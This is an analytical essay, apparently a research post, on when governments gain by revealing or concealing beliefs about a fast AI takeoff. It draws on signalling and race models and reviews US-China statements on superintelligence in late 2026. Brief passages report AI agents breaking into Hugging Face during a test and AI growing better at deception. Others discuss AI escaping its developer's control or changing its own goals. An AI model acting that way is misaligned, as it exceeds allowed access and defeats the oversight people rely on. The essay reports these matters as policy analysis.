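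A government's belief that a fast takeoff is coming could stay secret longest, because a few leaders can hold it without hiring anyone or building anything. But acting on that belief costs money, and once a government spends several percent of its GDP on computing power, a rival will suspect that it expects more than modest improvements in AI. A government that doesn't expect a fast takeoff couldn't easily prove it either, because a rival would expect to see the same modest budget and lack of large new sites if the program were well hidden.

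## When a state gains by revealing, downplaying or concealing

A government that can hide its belief in a fast takeoff does not always gain by hiding it. Political scientists have mostly studied the related question of when a state should hide its military strength. Their answers depend on what the other side would do if it knew the state's strength.

### Why rivals misstate what they know

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments fight when fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. Suppose two states dispute $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning all of it. Each expects to gain $30 from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30. But if both are certain of victory, each expects to gain $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

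States could resolve this disagreement by telling each other what they know, but each has reasons not to. A state may exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight to win concessions. It may also hide them to keep the other side from preparing or to avoid looking like the aggressor. Each side knows the other has these incentives, so it disregards announcements that carry no risk or sacrifice. In Fearon's model, it makes the same demand whatever the other state announces.

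In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, so they made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence than Russia and knew how much its own untested army had improved. Russia might have compromised if it had known this, but it had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and proof would have helped it prepare for war.

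Fearon concluded that a signal is informative only if a weaker or less determined state might not want to send it. Building weapons and mobilizing troops can meet this condition, as can a public promise if voters would punish a leader for breaking it. Voters don't seem to have punished American officials for announcing new Manhattan Projects without budgets, so those announcements are poor signals.

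A state that claims to be strong usually wants its rival to believe it, but a country leading in AI may not want its rival to know about its lead if that rival is still indifferent to AI.

### Acting weak

*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) opens with a puzzle from the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, China wanted to keep American forces from taking North Korea, but it sent only vague warnings and took none of the visible steps that would have made them credible. It secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into Korea, under orders to freeze whenever an aircraft appeared. In late November, the American command still estimated that China had no more than about 70,000 soldiers there. By hiding its troops, China gave up its best chance of deterring the Americans but gained a devastating surprise when they kept advancing.

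In Slantchev's model, state A knows whether it is strong or weak and demands a share of some prize. State B either accepts or fights, and it can pay to arm before fighting. Arming is worth the price only against a strong opponent. Take these invented numbers:

- A weak A wins 30% of wars if B hasn't armed and 20% if it has. A strong A wins 80% and 50%.
- Arming costs B 18% of the value of the prize, and war costs each side another 5%.
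- B initially thinks there is a 60% chance that A is strong.

If B arms, a weak A's chances fall by 10 percentage points and a strong A's by 30, so B will pay to arm only if it thinks the chance that A is strong is above 40%. A strong A can reveal its strength by demanding 73% of the prize, in which case B refuses and arms 64% of the time. Or it can demand 55%, as a weak A would, and B accepts. Either demand is worth 55% of the prize to a strong A on average. In equilibrium, a strong A makes the lower demand 44% of the time, which leaves B believing, after seeing that demand, that there is a 40% chance A is strong.

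In this example, acting weak avoids war. But if a strong A would rather fight even a prepared opponent than settle for the modest terms, it makes the modest demand hoping that B will refuse and fight unprepared.

Slantchev also found that strong states act weak less often when B gains more from arming, because B then arms on less suspicion. If arming costs 15% of the prize instead of 18%, a strong A acts weak only 22% of the time.

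A crash program is a much slower way of arming, but similar conditions should apply. A country leading in AI gains by downplaying its capabilities if its rival would start a program only after concluding that the leader was strong, and if that program would narrow the lead. Downplaying does little good if the rival would start on a slight suspicion. Rivals also have reason to distrust apparent weakness, since a quiet state may be weak or may be hiding its strength.

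### Whether an advantage survives discovery

A state that hides its strength can't use it to deter anyone. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the United States attacks, but keeps it secret. Real governments often face a harder choice, because some weapons stop working once the enemy knows about them. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines. It lost much of this ability after a spy ring revealed it to the Soviets, and took years to recover even part of it.

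Green and Long proposed asking how unique a capability is and how easily the rival could counter it. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a way to interfere with Soviet military communications in the early 1980s, called CANOPY WING. The United States had no other capability like it, and the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly cheaply, so secrecy was the obvious choice. But in 1983 the Reagan administration revealed that it could listen to Soviet air defense radio, to prove that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. That capability was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defense bureaucracy would probably be slow to change its procedures.

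Green and Long's 2020 article *Conceal or Reveal?* applies the rule to long peacetime competitions. In these competitions, a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability if that capability could be duplicated and the rival might struggle to respond.

A state can sometimes avoid choosing between revealing and concealing a weapon by showing what it does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding them false details about the technology. In 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this approach and adds that extreme secrecy can weaken a weapon because its users never practice with it under realistic conditions.

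The parts of an AGI program differ greatly in how much value they lose when revealed. A data center keeps working after a rival photographs it, but a secret training method loses most of its value once a rival can copy it. Any flaws an AI finds in a rival's computer networks would also become useless once the rival fixed them. A leading state could therefore show its data centers and let outsiders test a model while guarding its methods and the model's weights.

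### Showing a belief

A government that reveals its beliefs about takeoff tells its rival how much it thinks AGI is worth, and the rival can adopt those beliefs faster than it can match a capability. If Chinese scientists tested an American model, they might conclude that it was two years ahead of theirs, but they would still need to do the work to catch up. If their government read that the American president expected superintelligence to decide who rules the world, it could adopt the same belief that afternoon.

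Stating a belief also gives all of it away, because a belief has no hidden mechanism. The government can keep its evidence secret, but then the rival has less reason to agree. Green and Long did not extend their rule from weapons to beliefs, but if it is extended, a government should conceal a takeoff belief that it alone holds. Once the rival shares the belief, concealing it protects little. The belief may also reach other countries, much as revealed weapons technology can. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) debates that risk for weapons technology.

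A state can show a capability or a belief without showing the other. A government that demonstrates an AI for designing drugs shows a capability without saying anything about takeoff. The commission showed a belief in 2024 without an AI to demonstrate. A working AGI would reveal the capability and greatly strengthen the rival's belief in the prize.

### What racers know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues had found that teams that can see each other's capabilities may take more risks. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that this depends on how reliably the better performer wins. In their model, a state's performance is still its capability minus its safety, but luck also matters:

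chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*m* × *g*))

Here *g* is A's lead in performance and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.4, A wins 60% of the time if *m* is 1 and 98% of the time if *m* is 10. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because cutting safety increases a state's chance of winning by more.

If decisiveness is fairly low, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. States that discover a large gap compete less, and those that discover a small one still have no strong reason to cut safety. If decisiveness and enmity are both high, public knowledge can be more dangerous, because states that find they are close cut safety drastically. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is 6, where a state with a lead of 0.4 wins 92% of the time.

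They illustrate the effects of information with four historical cases:

| | Small gap with a capable leader | Large gap with a capable leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Private capabilities** | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear program | High risk: the American response to the missile gap |
| **Public capabilities** | High risk: the space race after Sputnik | Low risk: states that stayed out of a nuclear race under the Nonproliferation Treaty |

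The missile gap is in the right-hand column because American officials thought their country was far behind. One case per box is too few to test the pattern, so the table only illustrates it. South Africa was also hardly in a close race with a superpower.

Like Armstrong and colleagues' model, this model doesn't include a rival that is indifferent to the race until a declaration draws it in. It also assumes that both states agree on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest dropping that assumption in later work, noting that a state might cut safety because it thinks its rival considers the race decisive, even if it disagrees. For example, if Washington declared that it expected a fast takeoff in which a small lead would settle everything, Beijing might doubt this but still expect Washington to take risks, and might then take some itself.

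### A leader with an indifferent rival

A leader in this position usually gains by keeping quiet about the prize and making its work look like ordinary industry. Outright denial adds little to silence, because denials are easy to make, and it is riskier, because a rival that catches the lie will wonder what else it has missed.

The leader can make its modest claims convincing only through its actions. Selling the rival advanced chips or publishing its best methods would convince the rival, but would also help it catch up.

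Visible spending undermines a government's attempts to downplay a program faster than anything else. In the earlier example, money from Congress changed Beijing's estimate far more than a presidential announcement did, and officials could not reverse that by calling the program an aid to hospitals. Sudden silence can also reveal what a government believes, as the missing physics articles did in 1942, so a government that never publicized its work is in a better position than one that has just stopped. Even then, silence can only delay discovery until a working product appears.

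### A leader whose rival is already racing

If the rival already believes in the prize, the leader has little reason to hide its own belief, but it still has to decide how much of its lead to show. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the leader gains by showing a large lead, which may persuade the rival to compete less. If the race is highly decisive, the leader gains by hiding a small lead, because revealing it may lead both sides to cut safety.

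But a large lead can frighten a rival instead of discouraging it. In an earlier model that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard avoids a risky technology until it catches up if the two sides are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. China is a capable rival, and the hostility may not stay moderate.

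The rival might also attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state gets close to building it. The essay emphasizes the difficulty of making binding promises more than missing information. The leading state could be completely honest about its lead and still be unable to guarantee how it would treat the loser.

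If the leader wants to show its lead, it can let foreign scientists test a model on its own servers, which shows them what the model can do without giving them the weights. A state that boasts about a lead it doesn't have could prompt its rival to speed up and then be exposed, as happened to Khrushchev.

The leader could also try to mislead its rival. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how a state can reveal just enough about a system to make competitors spend money countering something they only partly understand. An essay in War on the Rocks says selective disclosure succeeded against the Soviet Union in cases such as the unveiling of the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft. This seems a poor tactic in AI. A rival that builds a radar to detect the wrong aircraft has wasted its money, but a rival that builds a data center for the wrong training method can usually use it for a better method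 the following year.

### A country that is behind

A state that is behind may win concessions by looking dangerous, but this also gives the leader a reason to hurry. A state that is close behind usually gains more by hiding its progress to look harmless. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race.

A laggard that is far behind and worried about the leader's haste may gain by proving that it is weak, because a leader that feels safe has less reason to rush. But weakness is hard to prove. If strong states sometimes act weak, the absence of threats and large projects is little evidence of weakness. Anyone can download an open model and measure what it can do, but its developer may have a better one that it hasn't released. Inspections would be more convincing, but the discovery of one hidden program, such as China's lithography laboratory,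 could undo years of reassurance.

A state that is behind also benefits if others believe a few months' lead doesn't matter, since they then have less reason to hurry. Xi's July 2026 speech would serve that purpose whether or not he meant it.

### A government that wants a treaty

A government that fears losing control of AI and wants every state to stop developing it can't keep its beliefs secret. To explain why stopping is worthwhile, it has to say that AGI is near and very powerful. That may strengthen its rival's belief that AGI is worth racing for before the states reach any agreement.

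In the earlier formula, a rival that both feared the speaker and believed in the prize raced, because its product of 7.2 was above the program's cost of 5. Suppose the warning also convinces the rival that there is a 50% chance its own AGI would escape its control and avert nothing. The share of the loss it can avert falls from 40% to 20% and the product falls to 3.6, so it stays out. A warning that persuades it only of AGI's power would encourage it to race.

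A request for a treaty is more believable from the country that is ahead. A laggard would gain from a halt even if AI were perfectly safe, so its rival has reason to suspect a trick. A leader can show it is sincere by pausing its largest training runs, admitting inspectors or sharing discoveries. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact that needs no outside enforcement, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, the pact prevents a race only if the leader's advantage is neither too large nor too small.

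A leading state that keeps building while it negotiates weakens its case. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another. Officials who spent years describing AI as merely a help to factories will also have to explain why anyone should believe their warnings now. A government that might someday need a treaty therefore has a reason to stay silent about its beliefs instead of downplaying them.

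### A government that needs public money

A democracy usually has to argue for a very large program in public, where its rival can listen. Slantchev suggests that this openness may put democracies at a disadvantage. In the example above from his model, if state A can't hide whether it is strong, a weak A can demand only 35% of the prize instead of 55%, because B knows it is weak. A strong A has to accept a higher risk of war to get the same 73%. Its threat is more credible, but B responds by preparing, which can leave A weaker.

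The government can still choose which beliefs to reveal. It could ask for the money on safety grounds, as Hammond did, without mentioning domination. This works only if safety could plausibly require that much money, and nobody would believe that laboratory security costs a trillion dollars a year. A single legislator trying to win the vote could also undo the effort by raising the argument about China in public.

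Briefing a few legislators in private would keep the belief more secret, but their colleagues would have to vote for something they couldn't examine. Green and Long describe a similar problem inside the Pentagon, where participants in classified war games sometimes have to take on trust secret weapons that one war-gamer called "magic pixie dust".

### An example in months of lead

The following example compares an open program with a secret one. The numbers are only illustrative.

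Suppose an open program speeds up the country that runs it by 12 months. It also raises the chance that the rival races from 20% to 70%, and a racing rival takes 18 months off the lead. That 50-point increase takes an expected 0.5 × 18, or 9, months off the lead, so the program adds 3 months on average.

A secret program gains only 8 months, because fewer people can work on it. If it leaks, the rival reacts as it would to a declaration. The average gain is therefore 8 months minus 9 months times the probability of a leak. At a probability of 40%, the gain is 4.4 months, which is better than the open program. The open program is better if the probability is above about 56%. Above 89%, the secret program is worse than no program.

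This table changes one number at a time and keeps the probability of a leak at 40%:

| | Open program | Secret program |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | +3 | +4.4 |
| Rival is 50% likely to race anyway | +8.4 | +6.6 |
| Secret program gains 6 months instead of 8 | +3 | +2.4 |
| Racing rival takes 24 months off the lead | 0 | +3.2 |

With the other numbers unchanged, openness becomes the better choice once the rival is more than about 33% likely to race anyway, because a declaration is then less likely to be what causes it to race. The dispute over whether China was indifferent therefore also affects the case for secrecy.

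The government could also fund the program openly but downplay its purpose. Suppose this gains 10 months if the rival is fooled, and there is a 50% chance that the rival sees through it. If a rival that sees through it reacts as it would to a declaration, the average gain is 5.5 months, which is better than either declaring the program or keeping it secret under the original numbers. But catching a lie may alarm the rival more than a declaration would. If the rival's chance of racing is then 90% instead of 70%, the average gain falls to 3.7 months, and secrecy is better again.

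A longer lead does not necessarily make a state safer. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 5% if the rival stays out of the race and 25% if it joins.

| | Average change in lead | Chance that the rival races | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 0 | 20% | 9% |
| Secret program | +4.4 months | 40% | 13% |
| Open program | +3 months | 70% | 19% |

The open program lengthens the lead and more than doubles the risk. The secret program looks safer here, but it may have too few outside experts checking its work. If that adds 6 percentage points to its risk, the secret program is as risky as the open one.

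Emery-Xu and colleagues also studied races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. In such a race, a country could be a year ahead, take every precaution and still suffer from an accident in its rival's laboratory. Both states then take less care, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions.

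## Both governments speak of superintelligence, September to December 2026

In the autumn of 2026, senior people in American AI publicly described their fears about the technology, and Chinese media reported them within days. AI company employees had already published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay about AI as an alien kind of mind, and admitted that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning such minds. *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (观察者网, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, explained the essay at length on September 10. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a Chinese report from the same day about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade.

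Chinese readers could also find the full argument for a fast takeoff. *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (余, 2026), a column on the Sina website, had summarized Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* in August. Officials in Beijing could therefore learn what some Americans expected without relying on espionage or a government declaration.

### A call to slow down

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI was advancing faster than its safeguards and proposed coordination among companies, the United States and other democracies, according to NDTV Profit. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" and wanted to keep restricting chip exports to China, Mint (2026) reports.

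Two days later, President Trump complained online of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, which he said pleased only China. "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so," he wrote. The same day, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called American appeals to slow down "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival.

Trump and Beijing each thought a slowdown would help the other's country. Beijing had some reason for its suspicion, since Amodei was asking for measures that would hold China back whether or not the Americans slowed down. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators inside the company, according to the news agency ANI, but that offered China no protection.

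### What Chen Yixin wrote

On September 13, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article about AI in a magazine run by the country's internet regulator. It appeared only a day after Amodei's essay and did not mention the calls to slow down, so it was probably not a reply. Chen called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States.

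His main fear was that people would use AI against the Communist Party. "Hostile forces" could spread political rumors with fake videos and automated accounts, foreign spies could sift data on a much larger scale, and attackers could find flaws in critical computer systems. He also warned that countries ahead in AI might use national security as a reason to restrict technology and "monopolize" industry standards.

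Thorbecke, in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, notes that Chen did not mention human extinction. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, an introduction to a French translation of Chen's article, finds that Chen kept closely to official language, including phrases from Xi's speech in July. The article therefore gives China a reason to speed up that doesn't depend on superintelligence and would apply even if AI brought only better hacking tools and more convincing fake videos.

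Other Chinese officials had already written about losing control of AI. In the 2025 version of its AI safety framework, the internet regulator warned of "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" that could lead AI to compete with people for control. The 2026 update, published the day after Chen's article, added that AI was getting better at deception. In January, the researcher Zeng Yi told 人民日报 (2026), the *People's Daily*, that humanity must avoid an AI arms race and that it would be better to go slightly slower and make AI safe. Chinese officials therefore knew of these ideas before the American warnings in September, though the warnings may have made them take the ideas more seriously.

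Chinese engineers mostly thought the danger was further off. Some told Mint that they were still at least months behind the Americans and that an existential threat seemed distant. Zilan Qian suggested that people in American laboratories might see more dangerous things because their systems were more advanced. If she is right, Chinese alarm could grow quickly as Chinese models improve, even if American officials say nothing more.

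The clearest Chinese attempt to catch up was a response to Anthropic's release of Mythos, a product that can find security flaws automatically. The release alarmed Beijing, which pushed Chinese companies to match it. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, claimed in August that it had matched Mythos. Its co-founder Tang Jie had told employees in July that the company would spend two years on a "Touch High Project" to build AI that improves itself. He also promised large investments in safety, including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions.

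### A dialogue with two names

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. According to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CBS News reports in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

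This disagreement is weak evidence about takeoff. Trump preferred his term because "artificial" sounded fake to him, and he used it for AI in general, including systems that already existed. An American official who talked about "SI" in late 2026 might therefore have meant a chatbot. A Chinese analyst who didn't know this could have mistaken an ordinary speech about AI for a forecast that machines would soon surpass people at nearly everything. China's preference for "AI" also doesn't show that its leaders think superintelligence is impossible.

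Trump was clearer about the race. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and had no reason to share its work because it was at least a year ahead, perhaps two. He didn't say what he expected the United States to do with that lead.

On September 29, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police", covers internal controls and outside auditors. On October 4, Trump chose his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. A "force" under an intelligence chief is easier to mistake for a crash program than the accord is, especially from abroad.

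### The warning in *Qiushi*

On November 16, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

The journal's website had published a milder commentary in July, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, 钟 (2026) wrote that more and more people considered loss of control a "real" risk. The commentary blamed the American market-led approach for neglecting safety. It called for governing AI faster and firmly rejected refusing to develop it.

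The November article in *Qiushi* didn't call for a slowdown either, and some readers might take it as the journal's view rather than a change in policy. Officials will notice what *Qiushi* publishes because of its authority, but its articles don't set budgets or give orders to the laboratories.

The journal's term, 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*), also raises a translation question, because some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "intelligence burst". In the Sina column, 余 used 智能爆炸 (*zhineng baozha*) for the intelligence explosion Aschenbrenner described. The looser reading would make the article weaker evidence that its authors expect a fast takeoff. It would do much less to weaken the evidence that they fear losing control, because a warning about human survival is alarming under either translation.

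A month before it gave officials a reason to fear advanced AI, *Qiushi* published an argument for building more of the computing power that AI runs on. Liu Yunjie, a leading network scientist, proposed a "high-speed rail for computing power" to link data centers across China. Ginger River's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* translates a passage in which he called computing power a matter of national security, because shortages could hold back industry and even defense.

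The table compares the main Chinese statements.

| Statement | Belief in a fast takeoff | Fear of losing control | Reason to speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, 2025 | Sudden leaps are possible | Yes | None apparent |
| Commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, July 2026 | Not clearly | Yes | Keep developing AI, but govern it faster |
| Chen, September | None apparent | Mainly fears hostile people | Rivalry and foreign technology controls |
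| Liu in *Qiushi*, October | None apparent | None apparent | National security and industry |
| *Qiushi*, November | Perhaps, depending on the translation | Yes, in the strongest terms | None apparent |

The reasons listed in the last column for speeding up are security, industry and dependence on foreign technology. A government can accept all of them without believing that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest. If American alarm was pushing China into a race for superintelligence, that belief should have become much more prominent.

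### "Joint guardrails"

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during another dispute over chips. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries had objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips through data centers in countries such as Malaysia.

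The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) published its 2026 report the day before the meeting. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) counts 30 recommendations, ten of them key, and describes AI, chips and data security as the report's focus. Two chapters of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) are about China's use of data and its attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the commission judged that China still had far less computing power, mainly because of American export controls, and found that the Chinese army was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips.

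In August, the commission's vice chair, Mike Kuiken, had called a national data strategy its most important recommendation. He had recently led its first delegation to China in seven years and complained of a cold reception. In 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), the China specialist Denis Simon says that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral investigator. His account supports the suspicion that Beijing would discount the commission's call for a race, although Beijing could still take the call as a sign of where American policy was going.

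In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed that people should always be involved in AI's military decisions. Trump then told reporters on November 20 that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". China's published record of the meeting was short and added little detail.

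Bessent described a limit on how armies use AI, which both countries could respect without slowing their research. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump, in a speech at the summit, urged caution with superintelligence but opposed "globalist" regulation that might stifle it. Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips.

Congress wasn't treating China as a partner either. In a joint report dated the same day as Trump's remark, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee compared Chinese AI models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which spread because it was cheap and then cost billions of dollars to remove. They described China's release of open models as a strategy to make the world dependent, and wanted an American alternative. China's willingness to give models away had been some of the best evidence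 that it wasn't racing to AGI, but the committees saw it as a way to win a separate competition for users.

### After Shenzhen

Chinese statements after the summit urged both caution about AI and greater use of it. In late November, Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a research institute linked to China's security services, wrote in a Communist Party newspaper that institutions were lagging behind technology. He wanted faster lawmaking on AI and preparation for the worst case, according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026). But his response to AI's dangers also included using AI in a national system to detect threats and reducing China's dependence on foreign technology.

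Gao Wen, who in 2025 had called AI a commanding height in great-power competition, told a forum in Hong Kong that development came first. He opposed restricting AI just because of fears, but Sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* reports that he accepted restrictions on systems that could go beyond their design or change their own goals. An agreement limited to those systems might be possible even with people who reject a general slowdown. Such an agreement would be difficult for companies like Zhipu, which wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

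In the United States, an unexpected warning came in November from Alexandr Wang, who had taken out the advertisement telling Trump to win the "AI War" and was now Meta's chief AI officer. He said that people could lose control of superintelligence and that avoiding this probably required the whole industry to change course. Common Dreams reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

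### A racer or a partner?

American warnings about superintelligence could draw an indifferent China into the race by convincing it that the technology is near and extremely powerful. They could also make China more willing to agree to limits by convincing it that nobody would control the result. The same warning often contains both claims, so its effect depends on which one Beijing believes more.

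In the earlier formula, a rival that both feared the speaker and believed in the prize could still stay out if it expected to lose control of its own AGI. Let *u* be the chance it gives to losing control, so that the product of 7.2 becomes 7.2 × (1 − *u*). With a program that costs 5, the rival stays out if *u* is above about 31%. Now suppose American warnings convince it that AGI is much more likely to be near and decisive, and *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The 7.2 becomes 18, and the rival stays out only if *u* is above about 72%. A warning that makes AI sound more powerful therefore has to make it sound much harder to control, or it encourages the rival to race. (An escaped AGI could also do harm of its own, which would lower both thresholds.)

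The case for seeing China as a partner rests on *Qiushi*'s warning, the incident channel and Xi's repeated calls for human control. The push to match Mythos, Zhipu's work on self-improvement and Chen's talk of a battleground support seeing it as a racer. Both cases are weak, because the regulator was already worried about control in 2025 and Zhipu's project began before the September warnings. China may have been following plans it already had while using American fears to argue for them.

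China's statements can't settle whether it is a racer or a partner, because it would probably make similar ones in either case. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds between the two. If a racer would call for human control 90% of the time and a partner 95% of the time, the call raises the chance that China is a partner only to 51%. Suppose instead that China uses the new channel to disclose a serious accident in one of its laboratories. If a racer would do this 5% of the time and a partner 40%, the chance rises to 89%. These numbers are invented, but the actions in the table below could be similarly informative.

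| What to watch | More likely from a racer | More likely from a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Beijing takes chips from ordinary users for one project | Beijing reports its largest training runs |
| Self-improving AI | The state funds it and hides the results | Regulators require companies to stop if tests go badly |
| Incident channel | China uses it mainly to complain about American accidents | China reports its own accidents |
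| Open models | Leading laboratories stop releasing them all at once | Regulators restrict only the most dangerous ones and explain why |
| Military AI | China accepts general promises but no checks | China offers ways to check that people make the decisions |

The first row has become harder to interpret. In October, Chinese authorities published guidelines for a national computing network, and Xi warned against "disorderly expansion" while visiting a computing hub. The guidelines and the warning sound more like ordinary industrial policy than a crash program. But Liu reported tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometers apart was 98% as efficient as training in one place. If this works at a large scale, scattered data centers will no longer be good evidence that China isn't racing, because it could combine them for a single training run.

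Beijing has reason to apply the same tests to Washington. By late November, the United States had tightened its chip controls and promised not to slow down, while its president talked about guardrails. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two leaders were expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. An agreement there to notify each other before very large training runs would be much better evidence of a partnership than another promise to keep AI under human control.
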